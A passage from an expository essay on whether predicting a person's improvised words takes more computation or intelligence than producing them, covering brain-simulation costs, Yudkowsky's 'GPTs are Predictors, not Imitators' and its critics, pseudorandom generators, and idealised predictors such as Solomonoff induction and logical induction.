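Dropping a simulated speaker at the first wrong word would cut the computation for blind trial to about a third, which hardly matters at this scale. Filtering looks feasible at Carlsmith's figures, but taking 29 minutes is too slow for a live conversation. To keep up, the predictor has to run a million simulated speakers at once in real time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, that takes about 575 machines like El Capitan. Having 100 simulated speakers left after filtering, instead of one, takes 57,500 machines.

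Zanichelli and colleagues' own estimates are less encouraging. They concluded that simulating one human brain with a moderately complex model, with five compartments per neuron, would need a large cluster, though one within reach of a system like xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 chips. If one simulated speaker takes up a good part of such a cluster, a million speakers would need roughly a million clusters. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of every 0.1 milliseconds, could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. But the bottleneck in these models is often moving data between chips and memory, which has improved much more slowly than raw computing speed over the past 20 years or so.

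### What these prices leave out

All of these figures are for running an existing model. Zanichelli and colleagues left out the computation needed to fit a model to data because it varies too much to estimate. The data would also be hard to get, because mapping a brain's wiring means slicing up dead tissue, and the largest human sample mapped in that detail is about one cubic millimetre. When Carlsmith wrote, no model of even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models reproduce specific behaviours.

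Carlsmith's estimate also concerns the tasks a generic human brain can do, such as solving a software problem or reviewing a scientific paper, rather than the prediction of one person's words. A model could do every such task and still never make up the words that a particular speaker does. Sandberg and Bostrom set a stricter standard, but they suggested allowing an emulation to differ from the original as much as the brain itself varies between repeated trials. Improvised words may depend on that variation, so an emulation that meets this standard could say "ringa" where the person said "mongo".

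Simulating every molecule improves the prediction only if the predictor has measurements of where the molecules are. Without them, the extra detail uses a great deal of computation to produce what amounts to random numbers. Carlsmith makes a related point about synapses, which release their chemical signal only some of the time when a spike arrives. A simple random draw can probably stand in for this with little computation, though Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways. If a random draw is good enough, a model that needs little computation can give the right probabilities for each word, even though it can't predict which one the person will say.

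The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt that thinking requires as much computation as the highest estimates. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Carlsmith cites Sandberg's calculation that this much power allows at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. He doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but it suggests that most of the 10⁴³ operations would go into simulating molecular motion that plays no part in thinking.

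### Predicting without simulating

The predictor described so far runs copies of people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky doubts that the Mind would mainly work this way. He argues by comparison that someone predicting how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly behaving like a flint, with a small extra part that works out which flint to be. This fits his view that identifying the speaker is harder than saying "mongo".

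The run counts support his view if the predictor searches by trial. Finding the right speaker in the right state took between 3 million and 10¹⁸ runs, and producing a word then takes one more. A predictor that gets the state directly from a measurement has no search to do, so the counts don't support his view in that case.

Existing predictors don't simulate a brain. Shannon's matching-pennies machine had 16 bits of memory. Llama-2, the 70-billion-parameter model from the social media experiment, does about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Simulating one speaker for one second at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 7,000 times as much computation. Llama-2 needs less partly because the heavy computation was already done in training, and partly because it has much less information about the speaker than a good simulation would.

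Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on someone's diary to explain what such a shortcut misses. They call the model a simulation because it reproduces what the person writes without the causes that produced the writing. An emulation also reproduces those causes. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model will probably invent something plausible, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

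Neither "Mongo" nor the missing memory is in the archive. An emulation could still find the memory, because the brain holds a lasting record of it, but there may be no such record of a word the speaker hasn't thought of yet.

### Dennett's Martians

In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what someone would miss if they could predict people entirely from physics. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they understand people as easily as we understand simple machines. They watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords.

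An ordinary observer who knows what the stockbroker wants can also predict that he will place the order, using a tiny fraction of the Martians' information. The observer takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating someone as a rational agent, working out what they should believe and want given their situation, and predicting that they will act on those beliefs and desires.

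In another of his examples, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after they overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. If the Martian knew nothing of beliefs and desires, it would have to calculate every turn of the steering wheel to reach the same answer, and the human's success would seem miraculous to it.

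The shortcut works because a huge number of different physical sequences lead to the same result. The husband can take a different road or stop at a different shop and still arrive with a bottle, because he corrects for whatever gets in his way. Someone who knows his goal can therefore predict that he will arrive with a bottle without working out how he gets it there. Dennett argues that the Martians would miss something real if they didn't see this pattern, even though they can predict each movement.

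Made-up words have no such pattern. An observer who knows that the speaker wants to please whoever asked can predict that the speaker will say some nonsense in the next few seconds, and that it probably won't be an ordinary English word. But crossing 20,000 English words off a list of a million equally likely candidates lowers the entropy by only 0.03 bits. The speaker wants a word that means nothing, and "mongo" serves that purpose no better than "mingo" or "tovash". The choice between them depends on details that the intentional stance ignores.

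Predicting improvised speech means predicting the exact words, and Dennett acknowledged that the intentional strategy can't do this. He wrote that it may predict with confidence which side a politician will take, but not the exact words of the politician's speech or the exact trades a stockbroker will make.

A predictor can also use a speaker's habits, such as avoiding repeats or drifting to a nearby sound, without working out what the speaker wants or where the molecules are. For digits and key presses, such habits have so far provided a fraction of a bit of information per choice. To get the remaining information, a predictor would need something closer to the Martians' method, along with the measurements that Dennett assumes they have.

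### A table of every answer

A predictor could also avoid simulation by storing every answer in advance. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). It stores every sensible typed conversation that lasts an hour. To reply, it finds one that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line. Block used the machine to argue that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

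A table for the Mind would have one row for each sequence of words it might hear and one column for each word that might follow. With a million possible words, a table covering three heard words would have 10¹⁸ rows and 10²⁴ entries, each a probability. At one byte per entry, it would need about 60 times the 16 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues cite as the world's digital storage in 2025. Keeping only the most likely next word in each row would shrink the table to 2.5 exabytes, which today's largest companies could probably store, but it would then give guesses without probabilities.

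Each additional word multiplies the number of rows in the table by a million, so 14 words require 10⁸⁴ rows, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Including the speaker's old posts adds far more rows. A typical Twitter user in Bagrow and colleagues' sample had written 26,800 words at about 6.6 bits each, so there are around 10⁵³⁰⁰⁰ archives as likely as that user's, and the table needs separate rows for each.

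Carlsmith excludes tables like this from his estimates because they need an unrealistic amount of memory. They would also save no work overall, because every row has to be filled in first. At 3 million runs per row, filling in the table for three words takes 3 × 10²⁴ runs, which is 3 million times as many as blind trial needs for the one row the Mind will use.

In principle, a predictor could look up the speaker's next words in the table, so it doesn't have to simulate the speaker at the moment it makes the prediction. Practical predictors save space by using regularities in what the speaker says, so that one rule covers many rows. The more regular the speaker is, the more they can shrink the table.

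### Does a good predictor have to contain a model?

People sometimes cite the good regulator theorem as proof that accurate prediction requires an internal copy of the person. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

In the theorem, a system is in some state, the regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together produce an outcome. The best regulator is the one that gives the outcome the lowest entropy. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action with a common outcome and sometimes an action with a rarer one. Always taking the first action would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so the original regulator was not the best. The best regulator therefore produces only one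 outcome in each state, and the simplest such regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

"Model" here means only this rule from states to actions. The theorem does not require anything inside the regulator to resemble the system's parts or go through the same steps. If one action is best in every state, a regulator that always takes it counts as a model, although it carries no information about the system. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state, which the Mind can't observe.

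The alignment researcher John Wentworth proved a more demanding version in "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem" (2021). His regulator receives only partial evidence and must store information about it before its task is specified. If the possible tasks are varied enough, its memory must contain the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence. A Mind that might have to answer any question about the speaker would need to store those probabilities. To predict one word, it needs only the probabilities of the next word, which a row in Block's table could supply. Neither theorem requires the Mind to simulate the speaker.

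If a predictor does simulate people, there may be a moral problem. In "Nonperson Predicates" (2008), Yudkowsky asked whether a model detailed enough to predict a person well would itself be a person. If so, a particle filter might create 3 million people to forecast one word, then delete nearly all of them because their words didn't match the real person's. Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that certifies some computations as not being people and never certifies one that is a person. Such a test could leave many harmless models uncertified, and a cautious predictor would run only the certified ones.

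## Whether predicting a person takes more intelligence than being that person

A person can say "mongo" in about a second, but a particle filter may have to simulate millions of seconds of speech to predict it. Yudkowsky's argument about language models depends on the broader claim that predicting what someone will say can take more intelligence than saying it.

### The argument step by step

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* presents the argument through a string of examples. Written out as premises, it looks like this:

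1. People who make up words can't get them wrong. Whatever they say is human speech, because a human said it.
2. A predictor can get them wrong. It does well only if it gave a high probability to the one word the speaker actually said.
3. Predicting a word can therefore take abilities that producing it doesn't.
4. A predictor with those abilities could also play the speaker, by saying the words it expects from them, and it would keep its abilities while doing so.
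5. Training rewards a language model for better predictions, and continues to do so after the model has matched the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky concludes that the intelligence of human writers is not an upper limit on the intelligence of a model that learns from their writing.

He uses an actress to explain how a predictor can play somebody less capable. If she knows you well enough to predict which mistakes you'll make, she can play you and make the same mistakes on cue, without being as error-prone as you. In his extreme case, a flint handaxe, the flint has no intelligence, but it takes a skilled toolmaker to predict how it will chip.

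Kulveit doubts that predicting someone's mistakes usually works like this. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to repeat the process that caused it. For example, if a pupil always forgets to carry the one, you can predict their answer by doing the sum without carrying. Predicting a random mistake is more like predicting lottery numbers. Made-up words are probably partly systematic and partly random.

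### Prime factors and hashes

Mathematics provides the clearest support for the third premise. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two primes. The person making the list picks 10,007 and 10,009, multiplies them, and writes 100,160,063 followed by the two primes. Anyone predicting the line from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. A computer can factor a number this small instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time when the primes are many hundreds of digits long.

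*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) includes a precise version of this example. It assumes that no efficient program can factor the product of two large random primes more than 1% of the time. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. An efficient program can still write complete texts of the form "The prime factors of m are ..." with exactly the right frequencies, because it can pick the primes first and multiply them to get m.

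An efficient model that writes one token at a time, from left to right, gets those frequencies almost completely wrong. For long enough numbers, the statistical distance between its texts and the real ones is at least 0.99, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the model did much better, people could factor large numbers by giving it the beginning of the sentence to complete.

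The difficulty depends on the order of the text. If the list gave the primes before the product, the predictor would only have to multiply. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, point out that a model able to insert tokens anywhere could write the factors and then put their product in front. The person who made the list likewise didn't need to be good at factoring, because they started with the primes.

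Yudkowsky also compares GPTs with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. He says GPTs have the much harder task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this depends on what the GAN has to do. He thinks continuing a given piece of text in a way that looks human is even harder than predicting the next token. Someone who has to convincingly continue a line that begins with a product needs the right factors too, so producing text is easier only for those who can choose how it starts.

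Yudkowsky's other mathematical example uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short string that looks random. One common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. A person can choose a sentence, compute its hash in an instant, and write down the hash followed by the sentence. A predictor given the hash first has to find the sentence that produced it.

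A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* worked out how training would affect a model that has to write a hash followed by the sentence that produced it. The model could secretly choose a sentence, print its hash and then print the sentence, and the result would look perfect. But training scores the model on other people's hashes, which almost never match the one it chose. It scores better by giving every possible character of the hash the same probability, for a loss of 4 bits per character. When asked to write a hash and its sentence, the trained model will therefore print a meaningless string followed by an unrelated sentence. In this case, training on prediction makes the model worse than a very simple program at producing realistic text.

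A hash protects its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try. If the speaker chose their next made-up word from a known list of a million and published its hash, an ordinary laptop could hash the whole list within seconds and find the match.

### A speaker with a secret rule

Computer scientists call a function one-way if it is easy to compute for every input but hard to reverse. More exactly, if someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives that output. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example.

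A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one that no efficient program can tell from a truly random string. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators or one-way functions exist, but if one-way functions do, so do pseudorandom generators. If neither existed, most modern encryption would be breakable.

A hypothetical speaker has memorised a random 128-bit seed and can run a pseudorandom generator in their head. The speaker uses the generator's next 20 bits to choose each word from a numbered list of 2²⁰ (about a million) made-up words. A listener knows the list and the generator but not the seed.

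After seven words, the listener has heard 140 bits of output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, and each wrong one has about a 1 in 2¹⁴⁰ chance of producing the same seven words. The expected number of wrong seeds that fit is therefore 2⁻¹², or about 1/4,000, so the seven words almost certainly determine the seed and every word that follows.

Even so, no efficient predictor could do noticeably better than one in a million on the eighth word. Suppose a program guessed the next word correctly 1% of the time. Over several thousand words it would make dozens of correct guesses, but on a truly random string it would almost certainly make none. Counting its correct guesses would therefore distinguish the generator's output from a random string, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

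Trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds would eventually work, but at a billion billion seeds per second it would take about 11 trillion years.

The gap between speaker and listener comes from the seed, which the speaker remembers and the listener has to work out. Arnon and colleagues give a general result about such private memory for programs that write one token at a time and can pass k hidden bits from each step to the next. A program that sees only the text so far can produce almost the same distribution, but it has to be about 2ᵏ times as large.

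| Private memory | Approximate cost of doing without it |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 times |
| 10 bits | 1,000 times |
| 20 bits | 1 million times |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10³⁸ times |

The resources needed also grow with the length of the text and the number of possible tokens, but much more slowly. In the worst case, a program that estimates the hidden memory from independent samples can't avoid the factor of 2ᵏ.

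This supports Yudkowsky's third premise, since predicting something can take vastly more computation than being it. But something can be this hard to predict without being intelligent. No supercomputer in the world could predict the login codes that a cheap key fob generates from a secret seed.

### Predictors can need more memory

Predicting a process can also take more memory than producing it. The evidence comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much structure random processes have. Its central idea is that two pasts are equivalent if they lead to the same prediction about the future. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that the optimal predictor that uses the least memory has one state for each group of equivalent pasts. Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that no predictor with less memory can be as accurate.

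Researchers in the field measure memory by the entropy of the states, so a state that rarely occurs adds little. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) gives the general relation:

E ≤ C_g ≤ C_μ

E is the amount of information the past contains about the future, C_g is the least memory needed to produce the process, and C_μ is the least memory needed to predict it as well as possible.

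If someone repeatedly presses one of two keys and switches keys 51% of the time instead of 50%, the best predictor has to remember the last key. Both keys are equally common, so this takes one bit of memory.

A generator can produce exactly the same behaviour with less memory. After each press, it has a 2% chance of choosing the other key in advance for the next press. Otherwise it stores nothing and picks a key at random when the next press comes. It therefore switches 2% + 98%/2 = 51% of the time. It stores a key only when it has chosen one in advance, so its average memory is 0.16 bits.

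| How often the keys switch | Memory of this generator | Memory of the best predictor | Information the past gives about the next key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 51% | 0.16 bits | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| 55% | 0.57 bits | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 60% | 0.92 bits | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |

Above about 61%, this generator needs more memory than the predictor, so remembering the last key is the better method. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) worked out the smallest generator for every process in which the next of two symbols depends only on the last one. They found that this generator takes one of three forms, depending on the probabilities, and that the memory needed for prediction and for generation differs most when the symbols are almost independent of each other.

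Improvised output may be fairly close to that condition, because people try to make each choice independent of the last. But the predictor's extra memory helps very little there. At a switching rate of 51%, one bit of memory improves the forecast by only 0.0003 bits over a predictor with no memory.

### Ordinary improvisation

Neither result shows that predicting ordinary improvisation takes more intelligence than improvising. People don't run pseudorandom generators in their heads. If they did, the simple programs that predicted their digits and key presses would have done no better than chance. Those programs did beat chance, though they were far simpler than the people they predicted.

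The result about private memory suggests how hard a better prediction might be. Suppose the only thing a speaker privately carries from one word to the next is a plan for the next word, chosen from about a million possibilities. That is 20 bits, so a predictor might need roughly a million times as much computation as the speaker. This is a lot, but far less than searching for a 128-bit seed would take. The brain stores far more than 20 bits, but the difficulty depends on how much of what it stores changes the next word and can't easily be computed from the earlier ones, which nobody has measured. The result also assumes that whoever builds the predictor already knows exactly how the speaker works.

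If fresh noise in the brain determines part of a speaker's choice of words, no amount of intelligence will help predict that part from the speaker's earlier words.

### Is being human a task?

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being an actual human. Since the task is different and harder, he says, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

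Kulveit accepts that learning to predict text doesn't stop at human level, but he rejects this step. Brains also predict their next sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. A friend of his worked on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, and to do so the friend's brain needed a model that could predict the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. Perfectly predicting either what a person sees or what appears on the internet would require understanding everything in the universe that affects it.

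Yudkowsky answered that he meant being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. He said he hadn't meant to compare that task with every task a brain could be said to perform.

Kulveit replied that the comparison still looked like a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. Predicting text is a task, while a human is a system that performs some tasks well and others badly. Comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting visual input well enough to get through the day, but he thinks that comparison tells us little. With more realistic standards, there is no obvious ranking. GPT-4 can predict text at GPT-4's level but would fail at the human task, while a human can do the human task but would fail to predict text that well. Kulveit adds that his phone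 can store a random number 50,000 digits long and he can't remember one, but that this doesn't make the phone smarter than him.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that the disputed sentence was about what training rewards. If a model with human ability could still predict better by becoming more capable, training will keep pushing it to become so. Yet another commenter pointed out that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, because humans do none of them perfectly. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was the reading he intended.

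On that reading the claim is right, and Kulveit doesn't dispute it, but it no longer supports the conclusion that GPTs will think differently from humans. A 2024 review posted with *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes this criticism, accusing Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and then going back to a bolder one. The modest claim is that GPTs train on a prediction task, and the bolder one is that they are predictors, not imitators or simulators. The reviewer says that if the issue is how a model thinks, it matters more that its task is different from ours than that it is harder.

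Kulveit thinks a model's limits matter more than its task. Brains and GPTs both have limited computation to allocate, which could lead them to similar methods or very different ones, depending on their design.

### Difficult tasks that a model never solves

Christiano agrees that GPTs could eventually become much smarter than humans, but he thinks you can learn little about a model from the difficulty of a task it performs badly. When a reader asked why, he described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that ignores the message and plays at random still wins a third of the time, and nobody would infer anything about its intelligence from that.

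Predicting made-up words may be similar. A model that has learned which sounds are common in English can give "mongo" a probability of one in 33,000 without any information about the speaker. It would be doing the same prediction task as Yudkowsky's Mind, in the way that the random player takes part in the encrypted game.

The analogy fits most other writing less well, because understanding a subject slightly better usually leads to slightly better predictions of texts about it. By contrast, breaking half of an encryption key usually wins no extra games, so training can't reward that partial progress. Whether training can produce a difficult ability depends largely on whether partial progress toward it improves results.

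Christiano suggested another way to test how much a model's abilities depend on copying people. You could ask it to predict how a news story will turn out, and then to predict what a person would say while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method does better, the model gets some of its ability from having learned to reproduce human reasoning. In 2023, he thought each method did better in some ways. He expected the copying to become unnecessary eventually, but thought AI could transform the world well before then.

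The commenter titotal used chess to argue that learning from people does limit a model. A model trained only on human games learns to predict human moves, so even if it predicted Magnus Carlsen's moves very accurately, it would play no better than Carlsen. Stockfish, a chess program designed to win, would easily beat that model.

Tom Shlomi, another commenter, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner first, you could ask a good enough predictor to continue a record that lists White as the winner. Shlomi thought this could produce play above human level. But the winning moves in those records only had to beat human opponents, and might still lose to Stockfish. Titotal accepted that a future model might beat the best humans this way, but maintained that it would still be matching patterns in human games.

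### People against language models

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read random internet passages and guess each next token before seeing it. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant.

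Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and they were right between 26% and 32% of the time. Some of the gap between people and models came from the unfamiliar way that models divide text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, although people may also have found those words easier for other reasons.

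Language models are trained to give a probability to every possible next token, not just to guess the most likely one. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so in a second experiment the researchers showed 54 people two possible next tokens at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate how much probability people would have given to the correct token. People again did worse than fairly small models. This estimate is less reliable, because it covers only 120 tokens and assumes that everybody would give the same probabilities.

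The experiments support Yudkowsky's statement that being human isn't enough to predict text as well as a GPT. They support Christiano and Kulveit just as much, because GPT-Neo-125M was far less capable than a person at almost everything else. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may have predicted text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and warns that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

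The models in the 2022 test are now very old, and newer systems give more direct evidence on whether human ability is a ceiling. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, mentions that an AI solved the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry, by applying an idea from a different field. A system that solves a problem nobody had solved has done more than repeat what people wrote. But this doesn't show that the ability came from predicting text, because developers now also train their models in other ways.

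### Restatements and later training

The same essay repeats the argument with an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are writing case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes down both facts. Someone trying to predict the word "fever" would benefit from a theory of the disease, although the doctor didn't need one to write it down.

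The doctor's notes are a better argument against a human ceiling than the example of made-up words. The notes contain information about the disease as well as the doctor, so a predictor can learn things from them that no doctor knows. The causes of a made-up word like "Mongo" are mostly in the speaker's head, so a predictor that worked them out would have learned a great deal about one person and very little about anything else.

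Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the training task doesn't describe how a trained system thinks. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Like Kulveit, he thinks humans are predictors in much the same way as language models.

Alexander describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line using points on a spiral-shaped curve in six dimensions, and in effect rotates the curve to compare that position with the length of the line. Nobody could have inferred this method from the fact that Claude was predicting a token. Alexander adds that human brain cells seem to track location using structures that are just as strange. Yudkowsky may be right that GPTs think differently from people,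 but finding out takes research of this kind, because we can't infer how a model thinks from the difficulty of its task.

After learning to predict text, current models usually get further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The 2024 reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay already called the limits of a model trained only on human text an academic question. Training that rewards a correct proof or a winning move favors doing better than any human example, so the argument about prediction is no longer needed to explain how a model could.

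This further training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. When a model has been trained only on human text, the probability it gives "mongo" is an estimate of how likely a person is to say that word next. After training on ratings, the probability reflects how likely the model itself is to produce the word, and it can rise because raters like the word, even if people are no more likely to use it.

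## What unlimited computing power would and would not supply

About seven words from the speaker with a secret 128-bit seed contain enough information to identify the seed, but a computer would need trillions of years to find it. An unbounded predictor, an idealised one with no limit on computation, would find it immediately and could then predict every later word. If the speaker rolled dice to choose each word instead, there would be no seed to find, and unlimited computation would not help predict the rolls.

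Mathematicians and philosophers have imagined several predictors without limits, and they differ in what they are supposed to know.

### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that later writers named Laplace's demon. It knows where every particle is and what forces are at work, and it can do any calculation. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it and that it would see the future as clearly as the past.

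The demon applies the laws of motion to the particles in the speaker's brain and surroundings, so it doesn't need the speaker's old posts. It predicts "mongo" with a probability of 1. If some quantum events are random, even the demon can calculate only probabilities.

Laplace thought people need probability because they lack the demon's knowledge. He worked out that if something has happened k times in n trials and you know nothing else about it, the probability that it happens next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This formula, now called the rule of succession, is the correction that turned three d's out of four key presses into a 67% forecast.

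### The logically omniscient Bayesian

A Bayesian predictor weighs hypotheses by the evidence, but the laws of probability require more than any real reasoner can manage. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has ever calculated the digit.

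Unlimited computing power would let a predictor work out everything that follows from what it knows, an ability philosophers call logical omniscience. If a speaker chose words using a seeded pseudorandom generator, a logically omniscient Bayesian that knew the generator could work out the eighth word after hearing seven. It would still have to learn about the world from observation, and if the speaker chose among a million words by rolling dice, it would give each word one chance in a million.

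Logical omniscience also leaves open which hypotheses to start with, and this can matter a lot. Suppose a speaker says "mongo" every time, and a listener uses Laplace's rule to predict only whether the next word will be "mongo". After 98 "mongos" in a row, the rule gives a 99% probability that the next word will be "mongo". But the rule starts by treating every long-run frequency as equally likely, so it gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the speaker will say "mongo" forever. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this the confirmation problem and say it has plagued many attempts to formalise induction.

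A Bayesian might start with a 1% chance that the speaker will keep repeating the first word, and otherwise expect "mongo" at its baseline rate of one in 33,000. After the second "mongo", this Bayesian would put the probability of the repeating hypothesis at 99.7%.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that starts with every hypothesis a computer could carry out. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards the programs whose output disagrees with the words so far and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest.

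Suppose a speaker has said "ringa mongo ringa mongo ringa". One program alternates the two words forever. Another alternates them for five words and then outputs "tovash". The second program contains everything in the first, plus perhaps 5 bits for when to switch and 15 bits for the sounds of "tovash". Those 20 extra bits cut its weight by a factor of about a million, so these two programs together favor "mongo" over "tovash" as the next word by about a million to one.

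Programs can also describe random processes. Hutter (2000) explains in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* that the method amounts to averaging over every probability distribution a computer could calculate, with simpler ones counting for more. These distributions include habits such as switching keys 60% of the time, which a short program can describe.

No ordinary computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, even with unlimited time. The predictor has to add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the words spoken so far, and some programs run forever without printing another word. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, relates this to the halting problem: no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will keep running. A computer can add each program's weight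 when it finds a match, so its total keeps improving, but it cannot determine how much is missing.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, combines Solomonoff induction with decision theory to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. If it only listens, it predicts no better than Solomonoff induction. But it can also gather evidence, for example by asking the speaker for another thousand made-up words before making a forecast.

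| Predictor | Evidence | Computation | Laws known at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's demon | The complete physical state at one moment | Unlimited | All of them, exactly |
| Logically omniscient Bayesian | Only what it has observed | Every logical consequence, immediately | None needed, but it must choose its hypotheses and their probabilities |
| Solomonoff induction | Only what it has observed | More than any computer could finish | None, but it considers every computable hypothesis |
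| AIXI | What it has observed, including the results of its own actions | More than any computer could finish | None, but it considers every computable hypothesis |
| Logical inductor (described below) | Theorems, as a slow process proves them | Finite, and growing with time | The rules of logic |

Only the demon has unlimited evidence. A Mind with Solomonoff's powers that had heard three words would still have heard only three words.

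### A reasoner that is still thinking

Garrabrant and colleagues asked what probabilities make sense for a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking. They imagine a computer whose program you know but whose output you haven't seen. You can work out the output by thinking alone if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, but no amount of thinking will help if the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see.

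Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one by one while traders look for bad prices. The reasoner must set its prices so that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits.

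Suppose the reasoner priced shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for many distant digits, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could sell the shares to the reasoner and make an average of 10 cents on each. To prevent this, the reasoner has to lower the price towards 10 cents. It ends up giving each claim a probability of about 10%, which is sensible for someone who can't calculate the digits yet.

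A logical inductor listening to the seeded speaker would probably assign each possible next word a probability near one in a million until its search found the seed. The omniscient Bayesian, hearing the same words, would have been certain since the seventh.

Unlike Solomonoff's method, logical induction can run on a computer. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and isn't guaranteed to produce good forecasts within a reasonable time. Logical induction is useful here mainly because it separates uncertainty that thinking can remove from uncertainty that it can't.

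### How much Solomonoff's predictor can lose

Solomonoff induction comes with a strong guarantee. Call the true process behind the speaker's words μ, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. This program is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of about 2^(−K). So for any sequence of words x, Solomonoff's total probability M(x) satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

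up to a constant factor. In terms of surprisal, a predictor that knew the true process all along would beat Solomonoff's by at most about K bits in total, however long the speaker went on.

For binary sequences, Solomonoff proved a matching limit in 1978 on how far the probabilities themselves can be off:

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

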